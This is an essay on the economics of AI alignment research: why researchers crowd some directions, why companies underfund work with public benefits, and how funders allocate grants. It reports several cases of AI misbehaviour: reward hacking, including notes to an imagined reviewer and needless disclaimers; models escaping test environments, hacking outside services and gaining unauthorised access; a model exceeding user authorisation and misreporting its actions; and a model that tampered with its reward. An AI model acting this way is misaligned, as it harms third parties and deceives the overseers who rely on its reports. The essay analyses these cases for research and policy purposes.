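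Bergstrom and colleagues imagine three specialists who could try to decode symbols found in a cave. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is 20, or 15 after subtracting 5 for forgone work, and getting started costs 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect 15 × 10/15 − 4 = 6 and Bob can expect 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Alice and Carol would also be a stable pair, but Bergstrom and colleagues argue that in general the scientists with the most capital will enter and the rest will stay out.

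Scientists deciding whether to enter the race ignore how much the solution is worth to society, which affects how many of them should enter. An extra scientist benefits society only by bringing the solution forward, but benefits personally from any chance of winning, including a chance taken from someone else. Suppose society discounts future benefits at 10% per unit of time and bears the same costs as the scientists. In Bergstrom and colleagues' formula, if the solution is worth 100 to society once found, Alice should work alone, because Bob wouldn't speed up the solution enough to justify his costs. If it is worth 400, Bob should join her, and if it is worth 1,000, Carol should too. But with a prize of 20, the same two people enter in all three cases.

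Chasing a big problem can be socially efficient, but only if the prize happens to attract the right number of people. Bergstrom and colleagues find that it can attract too many or too few. They also allow for prestigious problems that do society little good and important problems that academics undervalue.

In another of their examples, publishing partial results slows down a solution. Two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, study how a bacterium has spread from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. The first stage, genome sequencing, carries a prize of 60, and the second, working out the biochemistry, a prize of 30. If they can publish each stage separately, both do the sequencing, but Elton then drops out because his share of the smaller prize doesn't cover the cost of starting the second stage. If they can publish only a complete solution, both work to the end. Social welfare in the model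 is 55.28 when they have to finish and 51.03 when they can publish in stages. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this can happen. It does suggest looking for neglected work in the poorly rewarded stages of a problem, since people who can claim credit in stages will tend to leave those to others.

### Racing for protein structures

There is good evidence that scientists crowd into work they expect colleagues to value. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) returned to the Protein Data Bank and studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated a structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts a biologist would know before starting, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They assessed quality with objective measures of the structure and its fit to the experimental data,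 so a structure could score high on potential and low on quality, or the reverse.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, and Hill and Stein tested this in several ways. Controlling for the size of the molecule made little difference. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, federally funded teams whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other researchers' structures. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker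 in these groups' work, as expected if competition causes it. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields. Those randomly assigned to expect more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams recovered most of the missing quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment to do so. Assuming a typical structure costs about $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed structures. A wider range of cost assumptions gives an estimate of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

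The study supports the banknote inference for directions where scientists can easily tell in advance that a result will impress their colleagues. Scientists notice these directions and hurry to pursue them. But predicted citations measure what colleagues will recognise, so the study can't show whether anyone hurries towards work of great value that colleagues would overlook. Direction B in the eight-researcher example, for instance, would have scored low for potential.

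### What a trader can do and a researcher can't

A trader who is sure that a share is worth twice its price can bet a million dollars on it instead of a thousand, and can borrow to bet more. A researcher who is equally sure of a direction can only work on it full-time. To commit more than one career to it, the researcher has to persuade students or funders, who may be the people who doubt the idea.

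Traders can also sell their shares once other buyers come to agree with them. Someone who bought at $50 can then sell at $80 without waiting to see whether the company prospers. A researcher who has spent five years in an unpopular direction has skills, data and half-finished papers, but can't sell them to the people who arrive later. The newcomers may cite the early work, but they also compete for the remaining problems, and under the priority rule one of them may get the credit for the main discovery.

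Probably the most important difference is that traders who are right get richer, which gives them more influence over later prices. Suppose two traders start with $1,000 each and make a hundred even-money bets, staking a tenth of their money every time. The one who is right sixty times ends with about $4,500, more than fifty times as much as the one who is right forty times, who ends with about $80. This doesn't always work, because professional traders who depend on clients can lose them if their bets lose money before proving right.

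Scientists also become more influential with success, but a career has room for only a few changes of direction, so it is much harder to tell good judgement from luck. Reputation comes from results rather than forecasts, so a researcher who foresees that A will fail and quietly works on something else gets no credit for having known. Researchers also get credit simply for being well known, which is why the well-known labs in *Scooped!* kept more than half of the citations after losing to obscure ones. Bergstrom and colleagues leave open how scientists would behave if they accumulated scientific capital from one race to the next.

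### Nobody can short a research direction

A researcher who thinks a direction is overrated can only stay out of it or publish a criticism.

In Boomville, pessimists who didn't buy houses had no effect on house prices. Sceptical researchers have a little more influence, since each can leave a direction, but someone else may take their place. In the example of directions A and B with full credit for both, suppose that A's real chance of success is 0.3 although everyone believes it is 0.9. If all eight researchers knew the truth, five would choose A and three would choose B. One of the seven people in A now learns the truth and moves to B. The person already in B still believes in A and would now have to share the credit for B, so they move to A. The field again has seven people in A and one in B. It takes three well-informed sceptics to produce the five-to-three split, whereas one sceptic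 with enough money can push down a share price by short-selling.

Overestimating A can also keep researchers out of other directions. If direction C is available, no one chooses it while everyone believes that A's chance is 0.9. Once they all know that the chance is 0.3, one of them gains by choosing C.

Published criticism could correct everyone's beliefs at once, but critics gain little from writing it. A critic who is right saves other people from wasting their time, but those people have no obligation to reward the critic.

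*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule "systematically discourages replication", which means repeating a study to see whether its result holds up. It also argues that Kitcher and Strevens's case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. Strevens's argument is most convincing where a second discovery adds little. If the first result may well be false, a second attempt is valuable, even though hardly anyone gets credit for making it.

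Unsuccessful work often goes unreported too. ASU News describes how a preference for positive results keeps contrary evidence from being released, so some effects appear to exist when they may not. Hill and Stein cite earlier work on another form of secrecy, in which researchers don't disclose dead ends and others waste effort on them. A direction's published record is therefore likely to look better than the experience of the people who have tried it. Miller expected a similar upward bias in the price of a share that nobody can short.

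The rewards for coming second also affect how long people stay in a failing direction. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) models several researchers working on an idea that may be good or bad, who grow more pessimistic the longer they go without a breakthrough. If the losers benefit too much from someone else's success, people let others do the work and give up too early, but if the losers suffer from it, people work too hard on a failing idea because they fear being beaten. The efficient arrangement in this model gives the losers more than winner-take-all would but less than an equal share. The losers in *Scooped!* received 44% of citations, which is neither extreme, but the biologists expected something closer to winner-take-all. Fear of losing a race may therefore keep people in a crowded direction after its prospects have faded.

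Some researchers have tried to create ways to bet against doubtful results. In replication markets, for example, people bet on whether a published finding will replicate. Without such bets, a sceptic has little to gain from correcting a field's opinion.

### What this predicts

If credit guides researchers as these models suggest, a direction with a large, widely recognised prize should rarely stay empty for long, so an empty one deserves suspicion. A direction should stay empty more often if only a few specialists could recognise success, or if a newcomer working alone could achieve nothing there. An alignment direction whose results only a handful of people could judge would therefore be more likely to stay empty, at least where credit is the main reward.

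Researchers are likely to leave crowded directions slowly, and to doubt them in private more than they criticise them in print. One more person will probably add less to a crowded direction than to a similarly promising one that few people work on. A field is also likely to correct its neglect of a direction faster than its enthusiasm for one, as long as colleagues would recognise a success, because anyone who sees that a direction is underrated can work on it and get credit.

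This account would be less plausible if scientists who publish failed replications or damaging criticism did as well in citations and jobs as equally able colleagues who extend the original work. The same is true if researchers usually left crowded directions soon after the best-informed people lost confidence in them. It would also be hard to argue that popular directions have too many researchers if people who left them for neglected ones of similar promise achieved no more than those who stayed.

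Counting researchers can't test the account, because few people will work on a direction if its prospects are poor or if it earns little recognition. It would help to see what people who choose their work for reasons other than credit achieve in directions that credit-seekers rarely choose. The structural-genomics groups are a close example, since their funders want them to cover a variety of proteins. Their work shows that a funder can pay for such coverage directly, although most of the resulting structures never appear in a journal.

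## Which alignment directions pay a company to work on them?

An AI company can also pay its alignment researchers to work on directions that would earn them little credit, but it will usually expect the work to help sell its products or prevent a loss.

Economists call a benefit appropriable if whoever paid for the work can keep it. Appropriability is profit capture with money as the reward, and it varies widely between alignment directions. A company that trains its model to follow instructions better can charge for the model. But if the same company works out why trained models sometimes deceive people and publishes the answer, its rivals can use it for free.

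### Why companies underpay for knowledge

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson explained why private firms would spend too little on basic research. A firm weighs the cost of research against the revenue it expects to earn, but society also gains from what other people do with the findings. Basic research often matters most as an input to further research, perhaps in an industry where the firm sells nothing. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) makes the same point about some applied research, whose discoveries "spill over" to other firms and raise the return to society but not to the firm that paid.

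Let B be the total benefit of a research project, C its cost, and s the share of the benefit that the company keeps. The work is worth doing if B > C, but the company profits only if sB > C. If the company keeps a fifth of the benefit and the work costs $20 million, the total benefit must exceed $100 million for the company to profit. No company in that position will pay for work worth $60 million, even though the benefit is three times the cost. If no company works on a direction, that suggests sB is below C, but B could still exceed C if s is small.

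*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why a company can't easily raise s by selling what it knows. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Patents only partly solve this. If tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, a patent might make everyone who uses the metal for that purpose pay. But an inventor who is led by the result to test chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and so is anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could charge for all these uses. Arrow concluded that research whose only use is in further research is especially unlikely to earn a reward.

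A company can keep a finding secret instead, but then nobody else can use it. An AI company that hid a reliable way of keeping models honest would have an advantage over its rivals, but their models would stay less honest than they could be.

Arrow expected too little spending on research even where the inventor has a perfect patent. One reason is that research is risky, and insurance against a failed project would weaken the incentive to make it succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but he considered this an imperfect solution. Another reason is that an inventor may not be able to collect the full value of a large improvement. Suppose that customers buy 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars, and that competing producers can each make it for $60, so they charge $60 and sell 40 units. An inventor who cuts the production cost to $50 can charge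 a royalty of $10 a unit and collect $400, which is the whole gain, because the price stays at $60. If the invention cuts the cost to $10 instead, the inventor earns the most with a royalty of $45. The price drops to $55, sales rise to 45 units, and the inventor collects $2,025 while customers gain $212.50. Arrow tentatively took this as a sign of bias against major inventions. In this example the inventor misses less than a tenth of the total gain, so this effect probably matters much less than spillovers do.

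In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, written nearly half a century later, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his early work. He had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent scientific findings, because American courts have allowed patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. Such patents raise the share of a finding's value that the discoverer keeps. But he thought them bad for progress, because the patent holder can shut out the competing researchers on whom progress depends.

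Firms do some basic research anyway. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, describes how nylon came out of a Du Pont project that had no practical aim at the start. Du Pont sold so many chemical products that it expected to find a use for almost any breakthrough in chemistry. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises two more reasons from Nathan Rosenberg: a firm may have to do research to keep up with a research community, and in some markets research shows buyers that the firm is competent. The forum essay *R and D is a huge externality* points out that even an owner about to retire has a reason to care about distant profits, because the company's sale price depends on them.

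All these reasons apply to AI companies, perhaps more strongly than to Du Pont. A company that sells one general-purpose model to millions of customers can use an insight about how models behave in almost everything it sells. These reasons justify a company doing some basic research, but they don't make it pay for benefits that go to other people. Nelson also observed in 1959 that the vast majority of industrial laboratories favoured practical and immediate work.

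### Sorting alignment work by who gains

Training from human feedback is the clearest historical case of alignment work that made a product easier to sell. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 this way, called InstructGPT, and published the results in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even a company unconcerned about the long-term risks of AI would want that result, because customers could see the improvement as soon as they typed a request and the company could charge for it.

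Other alignment work prevents failures that would cost the company money. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward that Anthropic had meant for honesty. Both are signs of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. Detecting the behaviour sooner would have saved some of that time, and the saving would have gone to Anthropic because the training run was its own.

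The benefits of other alignment work go mostly to rivals or the public, or come years later. An example is research on aligning AI systems far more capable than people, the subject of the forum post *PSA*. Such research would improve few products now on sale. If it succeeded and the company published it, every other developer could use it, and most of the people it protected would never have paid the company.

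Research directions don't fall neatly into these groups. Interpretability research includes long-term work on how models reason, with no product in view, as well as work on detectors that a company needs this month. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. Counting interpretability researchers at companies is therefore a poor way to estimate how many are doing work with distant or public benefits.

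Even a company's work on its own failures has spillovers, because other companies can learn from it without paying. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### What failures cost in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked five services in the July incident, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI lost training time as a result. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. The company held back its largest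 planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause.

Some alignment costs recur, which gives companies a clear financial reason to reduce them. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. If that activity costs $100 million, the monitoring costs another $20 million, and an equally effective method that used half the computing would save $10 million.

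Safety checks can also inconvenience customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the checks on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. A company that can tell dangerous from harmless behaviour more accurately will annoy fewer customers.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain said the model had improved in some other respects. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1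 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

Anthropic made a larger visible sacrifice of product work when it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This company-wide effort was not a response to the summer's incidents, since it began in April, three months before Anthropic disclosed its own. The company worried that attackers would want to steal Mythos and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its defences. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The episode shows that a company will give up product development to protect itself, but most of the work was on security,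 which limits what a model or an intruder can reach, rather than research on making models behave as intended.

Anthropic's alignment work in the spring was a roughly month-long freeze on changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and repaired them before using them again.

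How much these events changed the incentives depends on who imposed the penalty. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because the model failed OpenAI's own standard. Customers never got to use it, so they had no chance to reject it. With a lower standard, the same test results would not have held the model back in October. The reward for passing is therefore only as dependable as the standard, and companies do revise such commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

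There are reasons for a standard of this kind. The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company and brought OpenAI a lot of unwelcome scrutiny, and a model that misreports its own work would presumably lose customers once they found out. But a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone shares the added safety, including rivals that keep training, so s is again small. Anthropic says that a company can decide by itself to put safety before speed, but that slowing the whole field requires coordination between industry and government.

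### Do companies pay only for failures they have already seen?

People who think commercial pressure brings alignment research close to efficiency can point to how much companies now lose when a model misbehaves. As customers hand over longer and more important tasks, a model that cheats or exceeds its instructions becomes harder to sell, which gives the company more reason to find out why it does so. The resulting work can greatly improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment work, so it was evidently paying for some of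 them before the incident.

Research that starts from a particular failure can also produce general knowledge. Nelson gives the example of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley then corrected the theory and won a Nobel Prize. Research on reward hacking may be producing general knowledge in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports a claim that applies well beyond the July incidents: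 extensive cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm in pursuit of a task. Anthropic published the result, so its rivals can use it. It also cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

The opposing view is that commercial pressure steers alignment work towards whatever sells or has just gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view rather well. It had become more persistent, which customers notice at once, but it fell short on staying within its authority and reporting honestly, which they may notice only after something has gone wrong. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. A single model can't establish that the gain in persistence weakened the other two behaviours, and OpenAI did refuse to sell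 it. Still, Astra scored perfectly on a test modelled on the last failure, and its successor did not behave well on everything that mattered.

Anthropic's account of its spring contains better evidence for this view. The company spent heavily on containing its agents and monitoring how its staff used them, but the July incidents occurred in evaluations run by outside organisations. "What this work missed was evaluations", it wrote, "and third-party evaluations above all." The people in charge were alert, well funded and free to interrupt product work, yet they still prepared mainly for the failures they could imagine. After July, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly added isolation, monitoring and wider use of methods they already had. OpenAI said it was applying its "core alignment techniques" at more stages of training and would continue to invest aggressively in alignment research, but it didn't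 name any new direction.

This narrowness matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. Arrow argued that researchers should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. Nelson's *The Economics of Invention* describes how the American atomic bomb project did this in the Second World War with five methods of producing bomb material. A method that had looked relatively unpromising produced the material for the first bombs. The government could pay for all five because it wanted the bomb, whichever method produced it, and did not need each method to be profitable.

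The jet engine is the counterpart in private industry. No established engine maker in Britain, Germany or the United States backed the early work on it. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, could not interest his government either, and found money through a small investment bank. By mid-1939 his company had shown that the engine was practical, after spending about $100,000. Established manufacturers had plenty of commercial reasons to improve engines, but they worked on the kind they already sold.

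Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies have a strong commercial incentive to work on failures that are expensive for them and have already been observed. An outsider who proposes a better detector for reward hacking will probably find company researchers working on one, and has reason to ask why they haven't already tried the idea. The absence of work on a direction is much weaker evidence that someone has considered and rejected it when the direction concerns systems that don't yet exist or harm that would fall mainly on the public.

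Some of those directions will start to pay as models become more capable, because failures that are hypothetical now will begin to cost companies money. That will be soon enough for work that researchers can do during a training pause of a few weeks, but too late for a method that takes ten years to develop, or to prevent a failure so severe that the company can't learn from it.

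## Who can act on an alignment direction, and what does it cost?

A direction that no company will pay for can still attract researchers if a university, a government or a philanthropist supports it. Whether this happens depends on how many people can independently judge the direction and decide whether to act on it, and on how much acting costs them.

### Counting the researchers

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was calling for a much larger research effort, wrote that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole. He took the figure of 300 from an earlier estimate that is now out of date. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that technical AI safety research had the equivalent of about 600 full-time people at some 70 organisations. These numbers are guesses based on each organisation's staff page,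 LinkedIn profiles and published work. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment research, since it includes work on protecting models from attack, but the count leaves out researchers who divide their time between alignment and something else.

The forum post placed 30 of these people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, made a separate estimate for the companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's count of people working on safety as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI may have hired many people between the two counts, but most of the gap between 15 and 200 probably comes from different definitions of safety work. The two totals also overlap, so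 adding them would count many people twice.

Many people outside the dedicated organisations publish on safety. Two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. Of the 954 with full text, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts. The list of organisations was incomplete, so the true number of links is higher. Even so, the pool of people who could take up an alignment direction is much larger than 600.

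Far fewer people can judge any particular direction. If 600 researchers split evenly across twenty directions, each direction would have thirty, and a newly proposed one would have no specialists to evaluate it.

### Where the money comes from

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that most organisations on the charity's job board depend largely on grants. The charity guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders and the amounts they gave in 2025 or expect to give in 2026. The shares below are each funder's amount divided by the total.

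| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% | No |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | $100m | 5% | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% | Yes |
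| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% | No |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | 3% | $53m | 3% | Four of the five |

Many of these figures are best guesses. They cover AI safety in general, including policy and training, and they count some money twice when one funder gives to another.

Much of this money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away their money. Moskovitz also put up $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round of 2026, and he was due to contribute about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, according to its launch plan. A researcher who is turned down by Coefficient and then applies to SFF and Lightcone Commons is still partly asking for Moskovitz's money, although different people advise him on it.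 But more than $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025, across all causes, came from outside Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Coefficient also pays for much of the training. It gave $50 million over two years to Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety. In 2025 it gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and gives newcomers grants. A year later, BlueDot took over Coefficient's own programme for people changing careers. Coefficient can therefore support someone at every stage, from learning about the field to getting a first grant and joining a research group.

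Several funders often back the same group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's principal supporters. We can't tell from this list whether each funder decided separately that the group was worth supporting or whether some were reassured by the others' support.

A direction that most people underrate is much more likely to find funding if many funders judge it independently. Suppose each of the thirteen funders has a 60% chance of wrongly turning down a good direction. If they judge independently, the chance that all thirteen turn it down is 0.6¹³, or about 0.1%. If they fall into three independent groups whose members always agree, the chance is 0.6³, or about 22%.

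People within a large funder can judge the same idea differently, though. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grant teams. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and around forty other people each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give in faster grants. Someone with an unusual idea may therefore need to convince only one or two people out of a hundred or so.

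Funders are harder to reach. Those that take general applications expect to give a combined $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. The others mostly look for projects themselves or invite proposals on topics they choose. OpenAI's foundation has no way for AI safety researchers to apply. A researcher with an idea that no funder has thought of can ask for only a small part of the field's money, unless a grantmaker happens to hear about the idea.

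### When a project needs two people to say yes

Yudkowsky built a toy model of how funders and researchers can fail to coordinate. Every project in the model needs an academic to do the work and a grantmaker to pay for it.

The academics want citations. If a project will clearly bring at least two citations per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work, one of them is practically certain to take it. Most papers get far fewer citations per workday.

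Yudkowsky first supposes that the grantmakers care only about doing good and will fund any project that produces a year of healthy life for $100. A project that would produce a thousand such years per dollar can still go undone because it would bring researchers too few citations. But one researcher willing to give up citations is enough to end this neglect, since funding is already available. A second such researcher would take the next best project, perhaps one that produces 500 years per dollar, and the worst neglect would soon be gone.

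He then supposes that the grantmakers want prestige, which he measures in "microHawkings". One Hawking is the prestige of being linked with the physicist Stephen Hawking. If some grantmaker will always pay $50,000 for that, grantmakers are buying prestige at 20 microHawkings per dollar. A project now goes ahead only if it offers both two citations per workday and 20 microHawkings per dollar.

| | Enough prestige for a grantmaker | Too little prestige |
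|---|---|---|
| **Enough citations for a researcher** | The project goes ahead. | One altruistic grantmaker can rescue it. |
| **Too few citations** | One altruistic researcher can rescue it. | It needs an altruist of each kind, and they have to find each other. |

If a project offers neither citations nor prestige, an altruistic researcher probably won't find a grantmaker to fund it, and an altruistic grantmaker probably won't find a qualified researcher to do it. Yudkowsky adds that academia is much worse at matching researchers with grantmakers than the stock market is at matching buyers with sellers, so even some projects that offer both may not happen.

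Alignment research looks more like his first case, at least by the funders' own account. Coefficient Giving says it puts impact ahead of moving money when the two conflict. If so, one researcher willing to give up citations should be enough to open a neglected direction. Coefficient can also act quickly when it likes a proposal. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

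But grantmakers need time as well as good motives. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment appeal for Coefficient, claims that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. The writer Scott Alexander doubted this, because he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and SFF's temporary recommenders manage to give away millions after a month or two of work. He couldn't see how SFF could be doing good and Coefficient could be desperate for grantmakers while these organisations were still short of money.

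The appeal's author replied that good organisations can stay short of money for several reasons. Some want to depend less on Coefficient. Others could put more money to good use, but Coefficient has other options that are at least as good. Coefficient may also have funded a group recently and not had time to check whether it now needs more, or the group may be waiting in a queue. Only the lack of time to investigate supports the claim that grantmakers are the bottleneck, so Alexander's objection has some merit. Recruiting organisations also have a reason to stress how badly they need people.

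For an unworked direction, the more important part of the reply is what the new staff would do. SFF mostly responds to applications. Coefficient increasingly looks for gaps, designs an organisation to fill each one and searches for somebody to lead it, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Grantmakers receive few applications in a direction where nobody works, so filling it requires this slower approach. A shortage of grantmakers therefore probably hurts empty directions more than busy ones.

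Good motives also don't guarantee good judgement. Yudkowsky's altruists know how many years of life a project will save, but alignment funders have to estimate what a direction is worth, and they may be influenced by how a grant will look in retrospect. If well-meaning funders share a mistaken view of which problems matter, a researcher who disagrees can't get funding, just as in Yudkowsky's second case.

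### A search for neglected work

Funders could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by paying someone to look systematically for gaps. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to do a broad search of this kind. He spent three months on it, and his report covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations.

He first chose the two parts of the field that seemed most promising and that he felt able to assess. These were advocacy about extinction risk from AI and making sure that advanced AI goes well for animals. He then listed possible projects in both areas and explained how each might help, who was already doing it, and its advantages and drawbacks.

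According to the report, too few people turn research into policy, and quick estimates put funding for this work at less than 10% of funding for research. The report also finds too little non-technical work that would be useful if transformative AI arrives within a decade, and estimates that less than 5% of AI safety resources go to animals. Dickens's four favourite projects were talking to policymakers, drafting legislation, persuading developers to train models that treat animals better, and planning for animal welfare after transformative AI arrives.

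Dickens acknowledges that he had no background in policy and spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He also says he didn't seriously try to measure how much money goes to research and how much to advocacy.

The most important limit of his search here is that it didn't cover alignment research. He thought technical work was better funded and that other people knew more about it. He also noted that many grantmakers were already looking for neglected technical directions, and pointed to open calls for proposals from the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is the banknote inference again, since he skipped alignment research partly because other people were presumably already searching it for gaps.

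That reasoning depends on the other people continuing to search, and calls for proposals open and close. According to Manifund, by November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's fund seemed to be winding down, and the Future of Life Institute's only open programme was for people who make online content about AI safety. Schmidt Sciences had closed all three of its AI safety calls for the year. Other calls were open, including ILIAD's for foundational alignment research and the American government's for university work on interpretability and control. But funders can only call for work on topics they have already noticed, so calls for proposals are better for filling known gaps than for finding new ones.

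### What it costs to start

A trader can act on an opinion for the price of a share and a small fee, while a researcher needs a salary for months or years before producing results. Schmidt Sciences offers $160,000 for a visiting fellow, with alignment and interpretability among its priority subjects. The Transformative AI Fund, one of the smaller funders in the table, typically gives grants of $10,000 to $150,000, so even its largest typical grant would not quite pay for one such fellow.

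Smaller grants are available, but many people apply for them. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Another new programme, grantmaking.ai, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 proposals, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Some of those may have found money elsewhere, but these numbers make it hard to conclude that nobody wanted to do a project just because it doesn't exist.

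The cost of computing power varies greatly with the direction. A mathematician working on the theory of alignment needs very little, while someone who studies how training changes a large model may have to train one repeatedly. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These commitments help the researchers who receive them afford expensive directions, but a researcher with a new idea and no track record will find it hard to get a share.

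Money alone won't buy full access to the most advanced models. Outsiders can study a model's internals if its developer has published them, but with most of the leading commercial models they can only send requests and read the answers. Anthropic's experiment on 80 of its real training environments, for example, required those environments and a model the company could retrain. An outside group with a better idea for that experiment would have needed Anthropic's permission. For directions of this kind, the number of groups that can act independently is close to the number of companies developing these models.

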